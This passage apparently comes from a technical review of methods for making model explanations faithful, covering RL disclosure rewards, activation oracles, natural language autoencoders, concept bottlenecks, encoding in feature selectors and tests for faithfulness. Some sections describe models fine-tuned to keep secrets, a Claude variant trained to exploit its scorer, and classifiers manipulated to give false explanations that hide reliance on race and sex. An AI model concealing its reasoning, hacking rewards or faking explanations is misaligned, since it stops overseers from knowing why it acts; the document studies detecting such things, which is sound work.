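The researchers used the most influential word, here "hate", to write explanations in three styles. The first lists the word, the second repeats the sentence with the word redacted, and the third rewrites the sentence so that the answer should change, as in "I love waking up early". To find "love", they asked the model for a word that would make the other answer very likely.

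They then fine-tuned Tulu-2, an open language model, on 50,000 of these explanations. Each training example contained the model's own answer, right or wrong, and only the words of the explanation counted towards the loss. They also mixed in 10,000 examples from the model's original training to keep it from forgetting its other skills.

To test an explanation, they edited a new input as the explanation indicated and checked whether the model's answer changed. For the version with 13 billion weights, the percentages of explanations that passed before and after training were:

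| Style | Sentiment of tweets | Whether one sentence follows from another | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the word | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| Redact the word | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| Rewrite the sentence | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

Eight of nine scores rose with the 7-billion-parameter version. Training on the correct answers to the tasks, without explanations, mostly left the scores flat or lowered them, so extra practice at the tasks doesn't explain the gains.

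The scores still look low, partly because many answers don't depend on any single word. Even the words that erasure identified as most influential changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer in only 30.4 percent of a sample of tweets. When there are two possible answers, no other single word can do better on the same text. The trained model's 25.5 percent is therefore fairly close to the maximum for one-word explanations.

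The improvement carried over to some other settings. Training raised the larger model's pass rate on tweets from 23.4 to 43.5 percent when it could list any number of words, although it had been trained only on single words. Longer lists can pass more easily because they remove more of the text. Doi and colleagues also found gains on classification tasks that were not in the training data, but only for one of the three styles. Transfer between styles was more consistent. A model trained to list the word behind its answer also got better at deleting or replacing that word to reverse the answer.

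The fine-tuned model is effectively an amortised explainer for erasure that shares a network with the predictor. The listing and redaction tests use the same redaction marker that was used to select the training words, so the model could score well by learning which redactions affect its predictions. The rewriting test is more independent because it replaces the marker with a real word. It also produced the largest gains, though not on every task.

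### Rewarding explanations that mention what changed the answer

Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning doesn't need example explanations for the model to copy, only a way to score the ones it writes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) bases this score on a small change to the question.

In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model must say why. It answers "to be helpful". The researchers insert one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and suppose that the model now answers "to take credit". Nothing else in the question has changed, so "secretly" must have caused the switch, and a faithful explanation of the second answer should mention it. The reward is:

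| | Explanation mentions "secretly" | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The word changed the answer | 1 | 0 |
| The word didn't change the answer | 0 | 1 |

For each changed question, the model writes 16 explanations, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The insertion changed the answer in half of the questions, so a model that always or never mentions the inserted word earns the reward only half the time.

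Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on two kinds of insertion. One was a random word, and the other was a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They measured success by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Before training, the correlations were near zero. Afterwards they were:

| Insertion | Llama | Qwen |
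|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.536 | 0.404 |
| Hint | 0.664 | 0.607 |

If explanations mention the insertion half the time, a correlation of 0.664 means they correctly mention or omit it in about 83 percent of cases, and a correlation of 0.404 means they do so in about 70 percent.

For comparison, Cheah and colleagues used supervised training to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552 for random words, but they usually still failed to mention the insertion when asked to explain their answers. Identifying what influenced an answer and disclosing it seem to be separate skills, and the reward trains disclosure directly.

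The reinforcement-learning models kept much of their ability on two datasets not used in training, where the best correlation was 0.691. They did much worse on the kind of insertion they had not been trained on. Llama trained on random words reached a correlation of only 0.178 on hints, equivalent to being right about 59 percent of the time. Llama trained on hints and tested on random words showed no similar effect, and neither did Qwen. So the models learned to disclose one kind of influence on new questions, but hardly learned to disclose influences in general.

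Some of the paper's figures need checking. It reports the same two figures, 0.664 and 0.607, for the reinforcement-learning models' explanations of hints and for the supervised models' yes-or-no answers about hints. It also reports 0.691 as the best result on new datasets for both methods. Results from different tasks are unlikely to match to three decimals this often, so they may have been mixed up.

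Training also made the explanations shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention something irrelevant, but they also give the reader less information. The researchers found no sign that the models were copying large parts of the question to make sure the right word appeared.

### Could the answers change to fit the explanations?

Cheah and colleagues do little to keep training from changing the model's answers. The model writes its explanation in a new context where the answer is already fixed, and training adjusts only the probabilities of the explanation's words, but it does so by changing weights that also produce answers. The researchers didn't measure whether the models became less accurate or how many of their answers changed. Doi and colleagues did check accuracy, which stayed about the same, but individual answers can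 change even when average accuracy doesn't.

The influence labels in this experiment record whether each insertion changed the original model's answer. If they stayed fixed, as the discussion of the method states, the model couldn't raise its reward by changing its answers. The test score, however, is supposed to compare explanations with the trained model's current answers, and Cheah and colleagues warn that part of the gain may come from those answers drifting towards the old labels. This is unlikely on the training questions, because the original model matched its own labels perfectly and could only drift away from them. The risk is greater on new questions, because if training teaches the model to write about hints, it may also come to rely on them more. Its explanations would then become true because its answers had got worse.

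The paper also describes the test inconsistently. One passage describes a comparison with the trained model's current answers, and another describes a comparison with the original model's answers. If the second description is correct, the score measures how well the trained model describes the original model, and could be high even if the explanations no longer fit the trained model's own answers.

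The researchers propose recomputing the labels as the model changes, which would keep the reward up to date. But if training also adjusted the answers, the model could earn a perfect reward by ignoring every insertion and never mentioning one. They also propose keeping the questions balanced, which would help prevent this. A penalty for departing from the original answers, like the one in DiET, would be a more direct safeguard. At a minimum, a study should report how many answers changed and whether insertions became more or less influential.

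The same issue arises when the training signal is an observer's ability to predict the model, as in *Self-CTRL* (2026). That paper gives the example of a model that refuses every request that contains the word "bomb" and no others. The rule is bad, but it is easy to state and makes the model perfectly predictable. An accurate explanation would at least expose the rule, but if training can change both the answers and the explanations, it could push a model towards such crude rules because they are easy to explain.

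*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that deliberately training a model to behave as its explanations describe could improve it, because an explanation may describe how the model ought to behave even when it doesn't behave that way. That may be a good way to correct a model, but it wouldn't tell a bank why its current model rejected someone.

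### Explaining a frozen copy

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing the model they want to explain, called the target, and training a copy of it to answer questions about the target. The target's answers can't drift, and the researchers can check the copy's answers.

One experiment used multiple-choice questions followed by a hint such as "Hint: A". A trained copy of the target model had to predict whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and if so, what the new answer would be. It got both parts right for 83.4 percent of questions, compared with 8.9 percent for the same model without this training. Without the training, the model rarely predicted a change, although removing the hint changed the target's answer in about half of the cases.

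The second experiment concerned *activations*, the lists of numbers a network computes between input and output. For example, when the target read "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The copy had to predict whether the target would still output "France". It was completely right 64.0 percent of the time, up from 5.0 percent before training.

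In the third experiment, the copy learned from labeled activation patterns to describe in words what kind of text makes a pattern appear. For 1,550 patterns left out of training, its descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the existing labels. Reusing the label of the most similar training pattern scored 59, so the copy had learned to do more than look up labels. It also did better than both the lookup method and an untrained model at describing complete activations, which it had never been trained to do, but its lead over the untrained model was smaller than on the patterns.

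Li and colleagues argue that models have privileged access to their own workings. When Llama 3.1 8B learned to explain Qwen3 8B, it was right on only 58.1 percent of the hint questions, compared with 83.4 percent for a copy of Qwen3 8B. But the advantage may come from similar activations rather than self-knowledge. Llama 3 8B, a separate model from the same family, described the patterns in Llama 3.1 8B as well as a copy of Llama 3.1 8B did.

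The hint experiment gives the strongest result on explaining answers, because removing the hint shows directly whether the copy was right. But its test questions had the same format as the training questions, so it shows little about how the copy would handle a different kind of influence.

### Reading what a model was trained to hide

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test on unseen cases. An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and a question about them. The researchers trained theirs on about a million examples, which consisted of questions about the instructions the other model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

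They then applied the oracle to models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. Each model in one group of 20 gave users hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle had never received activations from a fine-tuned model, and the word didn't appear in the text. The oracle still named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. For models that followed a hidden instruction, the oracle succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method.

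On three of four such tasks, the oracle matched or beat every other method, including those that only question the model. Adding more varied training data usually helped. These results are the best evidence that training to read activations carries over to new models and new kinds of questions. But the oracle still missed the secret word about four times in five, and naming a secret is easier to check than explaining how a model reached a decision.

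A common objection to these methods is that the oracle may just reconstruct the nearby text and draw conclusions from it. Tests with secret words partly answer this objection, because the text doesn't contain those words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for a different method. That method was trained on four ordinary models and applied unchanged to 12 secret-keeping versions of them, where it named the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions in the text.

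### Descriptions that must reconstruct the activation

That method, the natural language autoencoder, needs no correct answers for training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a frozen model. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the *reconstructor* turns the paragraphs back into an activation. The loss is the squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction:

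‖h − reconstructor(description)‖²

The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward rises as the reconstruction gets closer to the original activation. On three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

This is also joint training, so the two copies could again develop a private code. The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now start both copies on ordinary summaries of text and penalize the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. To look for subtler codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information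 must be in the meaning rather than the exact wording.

The verbalizer still regularly invents details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even as the reconstructions improved. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The researchers recommend relying on general themes, especially those that recur at several points in the text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to reduce such errors with a second round of training, because reconstruction alone doesn't show which content matters.

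Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but the description can still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a single book without describing its contents.

Experiments that change the activations provide better evidence. When Claude was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to Claude's activations. The rhyme changed about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house". In another test, they changed a description to say that even numbers would be penalized instead of rewarded, and Claude chose odd numbers more often.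 Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice, but point out that it could be a tendency towards a particular output rather than a belief about rewards.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tested whether the descriptions help investigators, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. This training led to odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. The paper reports that an automated investigator without access to the training data found the underlying motive 12 to 15 percent of the time with the descriptions, and less than 3 percent of the time with other tools. However, the verbalizer that wrote the descriptions started as a copy of the altered model, so it may have drawn partly on what it had already learned about the motive as well as on the activations.

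### Building the explanation into the model

All the methods so far add explanations to a model built without them. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the link between explanation and prediction into the model from the start. Their model, Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs, calculates how much each input word and each of a large set of human-readable concepts contributed to its output. It also retrieves training texts that it represents in a similar way. These contributions and texts take the place of a written explanation.

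The concepts pass through a *bottleneck*, a layer just before the output. For each possible next word y, the model's score is

score of y = sum of the concepts' contributions + remainder

Suppose the score for "goal" is 6.0, with 4.0 from "football", 1.5 from "sports news" and a remainder of 0.5. Switching off "football" at the bottleneck lowers the score by 4.0 with no approximation error, because the contributions are part of the calculation.

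Before training, the team used language models to tag millions of documents and merged the tags into more than 33,000 named concepts, from broad subjects to details of style. A trained annotator model then labelled more than a trillion tokens (words and word fragments) with these concepts. During training, extra loss terms rewarded the model for matching the labels and penalized it for relying too much on the remainder for its predictions.

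Steerling-8B is trained to fill in hidden words, so text with gaps is a normal input for it. Researchers can therefore measure an input word's importance by hiding it, without the distortion this causes in ordinary models, which are not trained on text with gaps.

The model has eight billion weights, about 4 percent of them in the concept layer. On average, it performs within about 10 percent of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing for training. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because the models also differ in data and training. The team made a cleaner comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept layer, using amounts of computing that spanned a 1,000-fold range. The layer caused a small loss in efficiency that did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately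 and relied less on the remainder.

The evidence of faithfulness is stronger for the concepts' numerical contributions than for their names. A concept labelled "sports" may also carry information about gender, in which case its contribution would be exact but its name misleading. Madsen and colleagues call this *concept leakage*. It resembles encoding by a selector, because the network below the bottleneck processes the whole text and can pass on information through the strengths of unrelated concepts. The extra loss terms discourage this but can't rule it out.

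The bottleneck also explains only the last step. It shows that the concept "football" raised the score for the word "goal", but not how the earlier layers detected that the text was about football. If a user asks Steerling-8B why it gave an answer, the reply is ordinary generated text. The bottleneck links each word of that reply exactly to concepts, but this doesn't guarantee that the reply correctly explains the earlier answer.

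## Testing whether a high faithfulness score is real

A high faithfulness score is some evidence that an explanation is right if neither the predictor nor the explainer was trained on that score. Otherwise, it may only show that the training worked. Hsia and colleagues showed how misleading a high score can be by applying their wrapper, which detects masked film reviews, to explanations made of randomly chosen words. The sum of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which is at most 1 under their sign convention, was 0.77 for the random words with the wrapper and 0.37 for LIME without it.

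The two main causes are encoding and a predictor that has changed to suit one explainer.

### A definition of encoding

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives the first general definition of encoding. It separates an explanation into two parts: which features the selector chose, and the values of those features.

In one example, a selector uses a patient's full record to predict whether the patient has bacterial pneumonia or a common cold. It then shows the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it isn't. Neither feature is relevant to the diagnosis, but the selector's choice between them reveals it.

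Write xᵥ for the values of a set of features v, and let Eᵥ be 1 when the selector chooses exactly that set and 0 otherwise. An explanation encodes if the label y depends on Eᵥ even when xᵥ is known, so that

p(y | xᵥ, Eᵥ = 1) ≠ p(y | xᵥ)

for some explanations that the selector actually gives. Suppose half of all patients have pneumonia. Among patients who are 170 cm tall, the share is also half. Among those for whom the selector chose to show a height of 170 cm, nearly all have pneumonia, so the explanation encodes.

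A selector that always shows the same features can't encode, because its choice never varies. A selector whose choice depends only on random noise unrelated to the label doesn't encode either. The new definition lets a hidden value influence the choice as long as this reveals nothing about the label, while Oosterhuis and colleagues' stricter condition doesn't let any hidden value influence it.

The definition covers selectors that leave out switch features, and also a less obvious kind of code. Suppose a review says that the reviewer had a terrible day and that the film was "not great". The selector uses "not great" to classify the review as negative, then shows "terrible" because that word is the stronger sign of a negative review. "Terrible" looks like a good reason for the classification even though it describes the reviewer's day.

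### Why retraining can miss the code

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") to address the problem that inputs with features removed are unlike the data the model was trained on. ROAR takes the features that an explanation marks as important, removes them from the training and test data, trains a new model on the rest, and measures how much less accurate it is. The larger the drop in accuracy, the better the explanation is rated.

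Puli and colleagues show with a small example how ROAR can fail. There are three fair coins, a, b and c. When c is 1, the label matches coin a 90 percent of the time, and when c is 0, it matches coin b 90 percent of the time. The selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c.

ROAR removes the coin that the selector shows. When c is 1, it removes a, leaving b, which is irrelevant, and c, which doesn't predict the label on its own. When c is 0, it removes b, and a is the irrelevant coin left with c. In both cases the retrained model does no better than chance, so the explanation gets the best possible ROAR score even though it leaves out the switch, c.

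Training the new model on the selected features instead doesn't solve the problem. Jain and colleagues train the final classifier this way in FRESH, and its accuracy can serve as a score for the selections. In the coin example, the classifier learns to repeat the value of whichever coin it receives and is right 90 percent of the time, as often as a model that sees all three coins. Coin a alone predicts the label only 70 percent of the time. The other 20 points come from the selector's use of c. Jethani and colleagues warned that a new model trained on the selector's masks can learn whatever code the masks contain.

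Puli and colleagues describe the FRESH score differently, as a test of how well the leftover words predict the label. The coin explanation gets a perfect score in both versions.

### What EVAL-X can miss

EVAL-X trains on random masks, so it never learns the selector's code. Given only that coin a is 1, it assigns label 1 a probability of 0.7. Its score is the average log-probability of the correct label, and Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible score never encodes. An explanation can reach that score only if its visible values predict the label as well as the full input does, so a code could not improve the prediction.

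This guarantee covers only the highest possible score, which short explanations often can't reach. If the selector may show only one coin, the scores are:

| Explanation | Encodes | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| a when c is 1, b when c is 0 | Yes | −0.44 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 |

The first score is 0.9 × log 0.7 + 0.1 × log 0.3. No other one-coin explanation scores higher, so optimising EVAL-X under this limit leads to an explanation that encodes. The ranking has some justification, because the selector shows the coin that matters, but someone who sees only that coin can't tell that c decided which coin to show.

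This weakness affects REAL-X, which trains its selector on the same kind of score. In the earlier tests, REAL-X could select several features and always included the switch feature. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature, it gave the encoding explanation for at least 80 percent of inputs in a synthetic test and for every image in another. Its protection against encoding therefore depends on being able to select enough features.

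Measuring EVAL-X by accuracy is also risky because accuracy ignores how much probability EVAL-X gives its answer. In the coin example, its most likely answer is right 90 percent of the time when it receives the encoding explanation, the same as with all three coins, even though it gives that answer a probability of only 70 percent. This may explain why Hsia and colleagues found encoding explanations with optimal EVAL-X scores. They considered accuracy and a ranking-based measure, while the proof concerns log-probabilities.

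EVAL-X can also be wrong. If it predicts "positive" from one irrelevant feature and "negative" from another, a selector can get a perfect score by choosing between them.

### STRIPE-X: a penalty for encoding

STRIPE-X, the remedy that Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × φ

Here φ is the average mutual information between the label and Eᵥ, given the visible values. It measures how much the selector's choice reveals about the label beyond those values, and it is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode.

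The encoding explanation in the coin example has φ = 0.102. With α = 20, the value used in the experiments, its score falls from −0.44 to −2.48. The other two explanations have φ = 0 and keep their scores, so both now rank above it.

An explanation that doesn't encode scores at least as high as guessing, which scores −0.69 when there are two equally common labels. A lower score is therefore a sign of encoding. An explanation that does encode is sure to score below guessing only if α is large enough, and weaker codes need a larger α. In the coin example, any α above about 2.5 is enough, but no single value works for every possible code. A large α also magnifies errors in estimating φ. At α = 20, an error of 0.01 changes the score by 0.2.

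To estimate φ, Puli and colleagues train a classifier to predict from the visible values whether the selector would choose those features. The classifier makes one prediction with the label and one without it. If adding the label changes the prediction, the selector's choice carries information about the label.

They tested the method on images made of four patches. The two on the left were coloured, and the two on the right each showed a cat or a dog. If the colour was blue, the upper animal determined the label, and if it was red, the lower one did. Higher scores are better in every column:

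| Explanation | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the animal that matters | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that matters (encodes) | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| Patch that best matches the predicted label (encodes) | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Upper or lower colour patch, depending on the label (encodes) | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

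ROAR gave two of the three encoding explanations the same score as the complete explanation. Only STRIPE-X scored all three below −0.69. However, an explanation that always shows the lower animal passes STRIPE-X, even though that animal is irrelevant half the time. A good STRIPE-X score is therefore evidence against encoding, but it doesn't show that an explanation is informative.

### A code in a language model's explanations

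Puli and colleagues also used STRIPE-X on explanations from Llama 3. They generated 10,000 short texts, each with one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film. The second sentence either confirmed the adjectives or told the reader to swap them. Llama had to judge the opinion of the film and list the words it based its answer on.

For the five most common selections, the EVAL-X score was −0.497 and φ was 0.114, so the STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below −0.69. In more than 70 percent of cases, Llama listed the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence, even though that sentence clearly affected the answer. For example, Llama listed "hollow" when the day was "resplendent" and the film "hollow", but listed "resplendent" when the second sentence swapped the adjectives.

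The prompt instructed Llama to include all the words it had looked at, but also to select as few words as possible. The second instruction may have encouraged the omission. Even so, the result shows that a model can give encoding explanations without training on a faithfulness score.

### Training explainers to agree

A common way to check whether training has fitted a predictor to one explainer is to see whether other explainers agree with that one. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) made agreement between explainers the training target, so their tests show how reliable such agreement is as evidence.

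Their method, PEAR, trains a predictor so that two explainers give similar feature attributions. One uses the gradient of the output at the input. The other, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path to the input. PEAR minimizes

(1 − λ) × prediction loss − λ × [μ × rank correlation + (1 − μ) × score correlation]

The rank correlation compares the explainers' rankings of the features by importance, and the score correlation compares their importance scores. The paper's formula has a plus sign before the second term, which would reward disagreement. Agreement rose in the experiments, so the plus sign is probably a misprint.

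With λ = 0.5, the two explainers agreed on which of two features mattered more in 96 percent of comparisons on Californian housing test data, up from 87 percent. Agreement also rose from 56 to 79 percent between two explainers that weren't used in training, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input.

Accuracy fell moderately with λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.75, by 0.1 points on bank marketing data, 1.2 on electricity data and 1.7 on housing data. One housing model trained only on the score correlation reached 80.3 percent, below the linear model's 81.5, although Schwarzschild and colleagues say their models always beat a linear model.

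### Junk features and growing linearity

Explainers could also agree because they all give the same uninformative answer. To check this, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random noise, then counted how often explainers placed at least one noise feature among the five most important. If the explainers had ranked features at random, this would have happened more than 98 percent of the time.

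Schwarzschild and colleagues tested six explainers on three datasets. PEAR lowered the rate of junk features in 12 of the 18 combinations, left it at zero in one and raised it in five. For SmoothGrad on the bank data, the rate fell from 43.1 to 0.1 percent. They conclude that training didn't corrupt the explanations. That fairly describes the overall pattern, but all five increases were on the housing data, where agreement had improved so much. SHAP's rate there more than doubled, from 8.7 to 20.4 percent.

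A predictor can overfit and use noise, so a junk feature in an explanation isn't always an error in the explainer. Shuffling the feature's values among inputs would help distinguish the two cases. If the outputs change, the predictor uses the feature.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also suspected that PEAR makes predictors more linear. If the gradient is constant along the path to an input, the predictor is linear along that path and the two explainers agree. To test this, they drew planes through sets of three data points, fitted a linear formula to the predictor's outputs on each plane and recorded the error. On the electricity data, the error fell as λ rose.

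Linearity doesn't fully explain the agreement, though. Weight decay, a common penalty on the size of a network's weights, reduced the error by a similar amount but barely improved agreement. It is still unclear what else PEAR changes. The more linear predictor is also a different model, so the higher agreement doesn't show which explainer was right about the original.

### Predictors trained to give false explanations

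A model can also be trained to give wrong explanations. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned image classifiers with the usual prediction loss plus a penalty that pushed the classifiers' heat maps towards a chosen false pattern. One version moved the highlighted area to the edge of every picture. Another swapped the explanations for "elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures that contained both.

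Researchers trained three networks to move Grad-CAM's heat maps to the edge of the image and succeeded on 82 to 97 percent of test photographs. Across all their manipulations, the share of photographs classified correctly fell by only 0.2 to 3.1 points. They also hid an income classifier's apparent reliance on race and sex while its accuracy stayed essentially the same.

A second explainer sometimes exposes the manipulation. Networks trained to push Grad-CAM's heat maps to the edge of the image rarely fooled LRP, a method that traces the output back through the network layer by layer. But some networks trained to fool LRP also fooled Grad-CAM on more than 60 percent of photographs, so two explainers can agree and both be wrong. SmoothGrad was harder to fool, because making its heat maps convincingly false lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, even when the right answer only had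 to be among the network's top five guesses.

To test whether the predictor itself had changed, Heo and colleagues altered parts of each image in the order of importance given by a heat map and measured how much the prediction worsened. With the original heat maps, predictions worsened almost identically for the original and manipulated predictors. With the false heat maps, both predictors' predictions worsened less than when parts were altered in random order. The manipulated predictor therefore still relied on much the same parts of the image, and its new explanations were wrong.

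Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on classifiers manipulated in this way, with gradients that pointed to the top left corner of every image. The table gives the overlap between each method's explanation and the known signal:

| | Digits, normal | Digits, manipulated | X-rays, normal | X-rays, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.454 | 0.821 | 0.631 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.004 |
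| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.158 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

DiET barely changed on the digits but lost accuracy on the X-rays. Even there, about 77 percent of the pixels it marked were correct, assuming the marked region and the signal were the same size. FullGrad, the best gradient-based method, failed almost completely on the X-rays.

DiET probably did well because it depends on how the output changes when whole regions disappear, while the manipulation targeted the gradient at the original image. DiET also retrains a copy of the classifier, which may undo some of the manipulation. But the test didn't include a classifier trained to fool DiET itself, and methods that mask features can also be fooled. Hsia and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues had earlier built a classifier that hid its use of a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP.

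### A test procedure

The tests below check for encoding first, because encoding can make the later scores meaningless. All the tests should be run on data that was not used in training or in choosing settings.

1. Train an independent evaluator in the same way as EVAL-X. Its targets should be the true labels if the explanation is about the data, and the predictor's outputs if it is about the predictor. Compare its average log-probability on the selected features with that of the selector's own predictor. A large gap suggests a code, though an evaluator that handles sparse masks badly can also cause one. If there is no gap, the selector may still be leaving out a switch feature, so add the STRIPE-X penalty. Before relying on the result, build one explanation that encodes and one that doesn't, and check that the test tells them apart.

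2. Use an explainer and a metric that training didn't use. The second explainer should work differently from the first, for example by hiding features if the first uses gradients. If only the original explainer or metric improves, the predictor has probably adapted to it. An improvement on both is better evidence, as when ExpO's gains carried over to MAPLE, but related methods can share the same error. DeepFaith's ranking, which reused measures from its training, does not pass this test.

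3. Plant a signal. Add something to the data that determines the label, train the predictor, and confirm that it relies on the signal, as Bhalla and colleagues did by moving the noise patches on their X-rays to the other class. An explanation that misses such a signal is wrong about the predictor. It is worth planting a switch feature too, since a method can find a patch and still omit a switch. Success shows that the method can find signals of that kind, but natural signals may be harder to find.

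4. Add junk features. Train one predictor with the explanation penalty and one without it on the same enlarged data, and compare how often junk appears among the top features. If it appears more often with the penalty, shuffle the junk values. If the outputs don't change, the explanation is wrong. If they do, the predictor has learned to use noise. A low rate of junk shows that the explainer can recognise useless features, but not that it ranks the useful ones correctly.

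5. Compare the predictor with its earlier version. Count how many answers changed, then hide features in both versions, first in the order given by the old explanations and then in the order given by the new ones. If the old order causes larger drops in both, as in Heo and colleagues' test, the new explanations are misleading. If each order works best on its own version, the predictor now relies on different features, and the new explanations shouldn't be used to justify past decisions. If the new order works best on both, the explanations have probably improved for the old predictor as well. A jointly trained predictor has no earlier version, but an ordinary model trained on the same data can show whether joint training changed which features matter.

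## Testing explanations on data unlike the training data

Researchers usually hold out a random part of their dataset for testing and train on the rest. Testing on the held-out part detects explainers that have memorised their training examples, but not those that rely on a pattern specific to that dataset, because the held-out part contains the same pattern. ExpO's gains on held-out data, for example, are weak evidence that it would also help on a different population.

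Suppose a bank trained its loan model on salaried employees and now opens applications to the self-employed. It needs to know whether the predictor is still accurate, whether the explanations still match what the predictor relies on, and, if they don't, whether the explainer or the predictor is at fault. Answering one question doesn't answer the others. The model might reject good self-employed applicants because their records show zero years in their current job. An explanation that names job tenure is then faithful, and it helps the bank find the mistake. The model can also predict well while the explainer names the wrong features.

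"Out-of-distribution" is the usual term for data unlike the training data, but it has a second meaning in this literature. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) uses it for inputs that an explanation method has altered, for instance by masking. A text from a new domain is out-of-distribution in both senses when researchers hide some of its words.

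### Accuracy in a new domain

*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers trained to base their answers on the words people had marked as important. The training loss penalizes disagreement between the classifier's feature attributions and the human markings. The paper measures the classifiers' accuracy, but not the faithfulness of their attributions, on three kinds of data: other datasets for the same task, real examples edited to change their meaning (such as "big dog" to "small dog"), and template sentences that test single skills, such as handling negation.

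Accuracy in the original domain hardly separated the training methods. These are the percentages of correct answers for classifiers trained on sentences from film reviews:

| Training | Film sentences | Restaurant reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| Attention matched to human markings | 94.3 | 94.6 | 96.7 |
| Trained extractor matched to human markings | 94.1 | 83.6 | 74.7 |

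The last two rows differ by 0.2 points on film sentences and by 22 points on long film reviews. Each figure is the average of only three runs, which varied widely on the long reviews. The extractor in the last row comes from *UNIREX* (2021), which normally also trains the predictor on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Joshi and colleagues left out this training because of the computation it requires, and they suggest this may explain the poor results.

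Classifiers trained on human explanations may do better on data unlike the training data without relying much more on the words people marked. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this with attribution methods that the training had not used. They trained classifiers to match attention in the last layer to the human markings. On a scale where 100 means that every marked word ranks above every other word, the score for last-layer attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6. Of the five other attribution methods, four changed by at most 0.3 points and the fifth rose from 59.0 to 64.5. The classifiers had mostly learned to produce attention that matched the markings in one layer. Their F1 score on long film reviews still rose from 91.0 to 93.1, partly because fewer runs generalised badly.

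Ferreira and colleagues also forced closer agreement with a method that traces attention through all the layers. This time the other methods' scores rose too, so the classifiers probably did rely more on the marked words. But F1 fell to 89.6 on the long film reviews and from 94.4 to 92.4 on restaurant reviews. Better accuracy in a new domain is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is right.

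### Models that predict from selected words

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, ran the first broad test of explanations in new domains. They used two groups of three review collections. The first group was SST (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (full film reviews) and Yelp (mostly restaurants), and the second was Amazon reviews of digital music, groceries and musical instruments. They trained models on each collection and tested them, without retraining, on the other two in its group, giving 12 transfers.

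Two of the models, FRESH and HardKuma, predict from selected words only. HardKuma trains its selector and predictor jointly. In nine of the 12 transfers, its F1 score was not significantly different from that of a similar model trained on full texts. The same was true of FRESH in five transfers, using the two best attribution methods.

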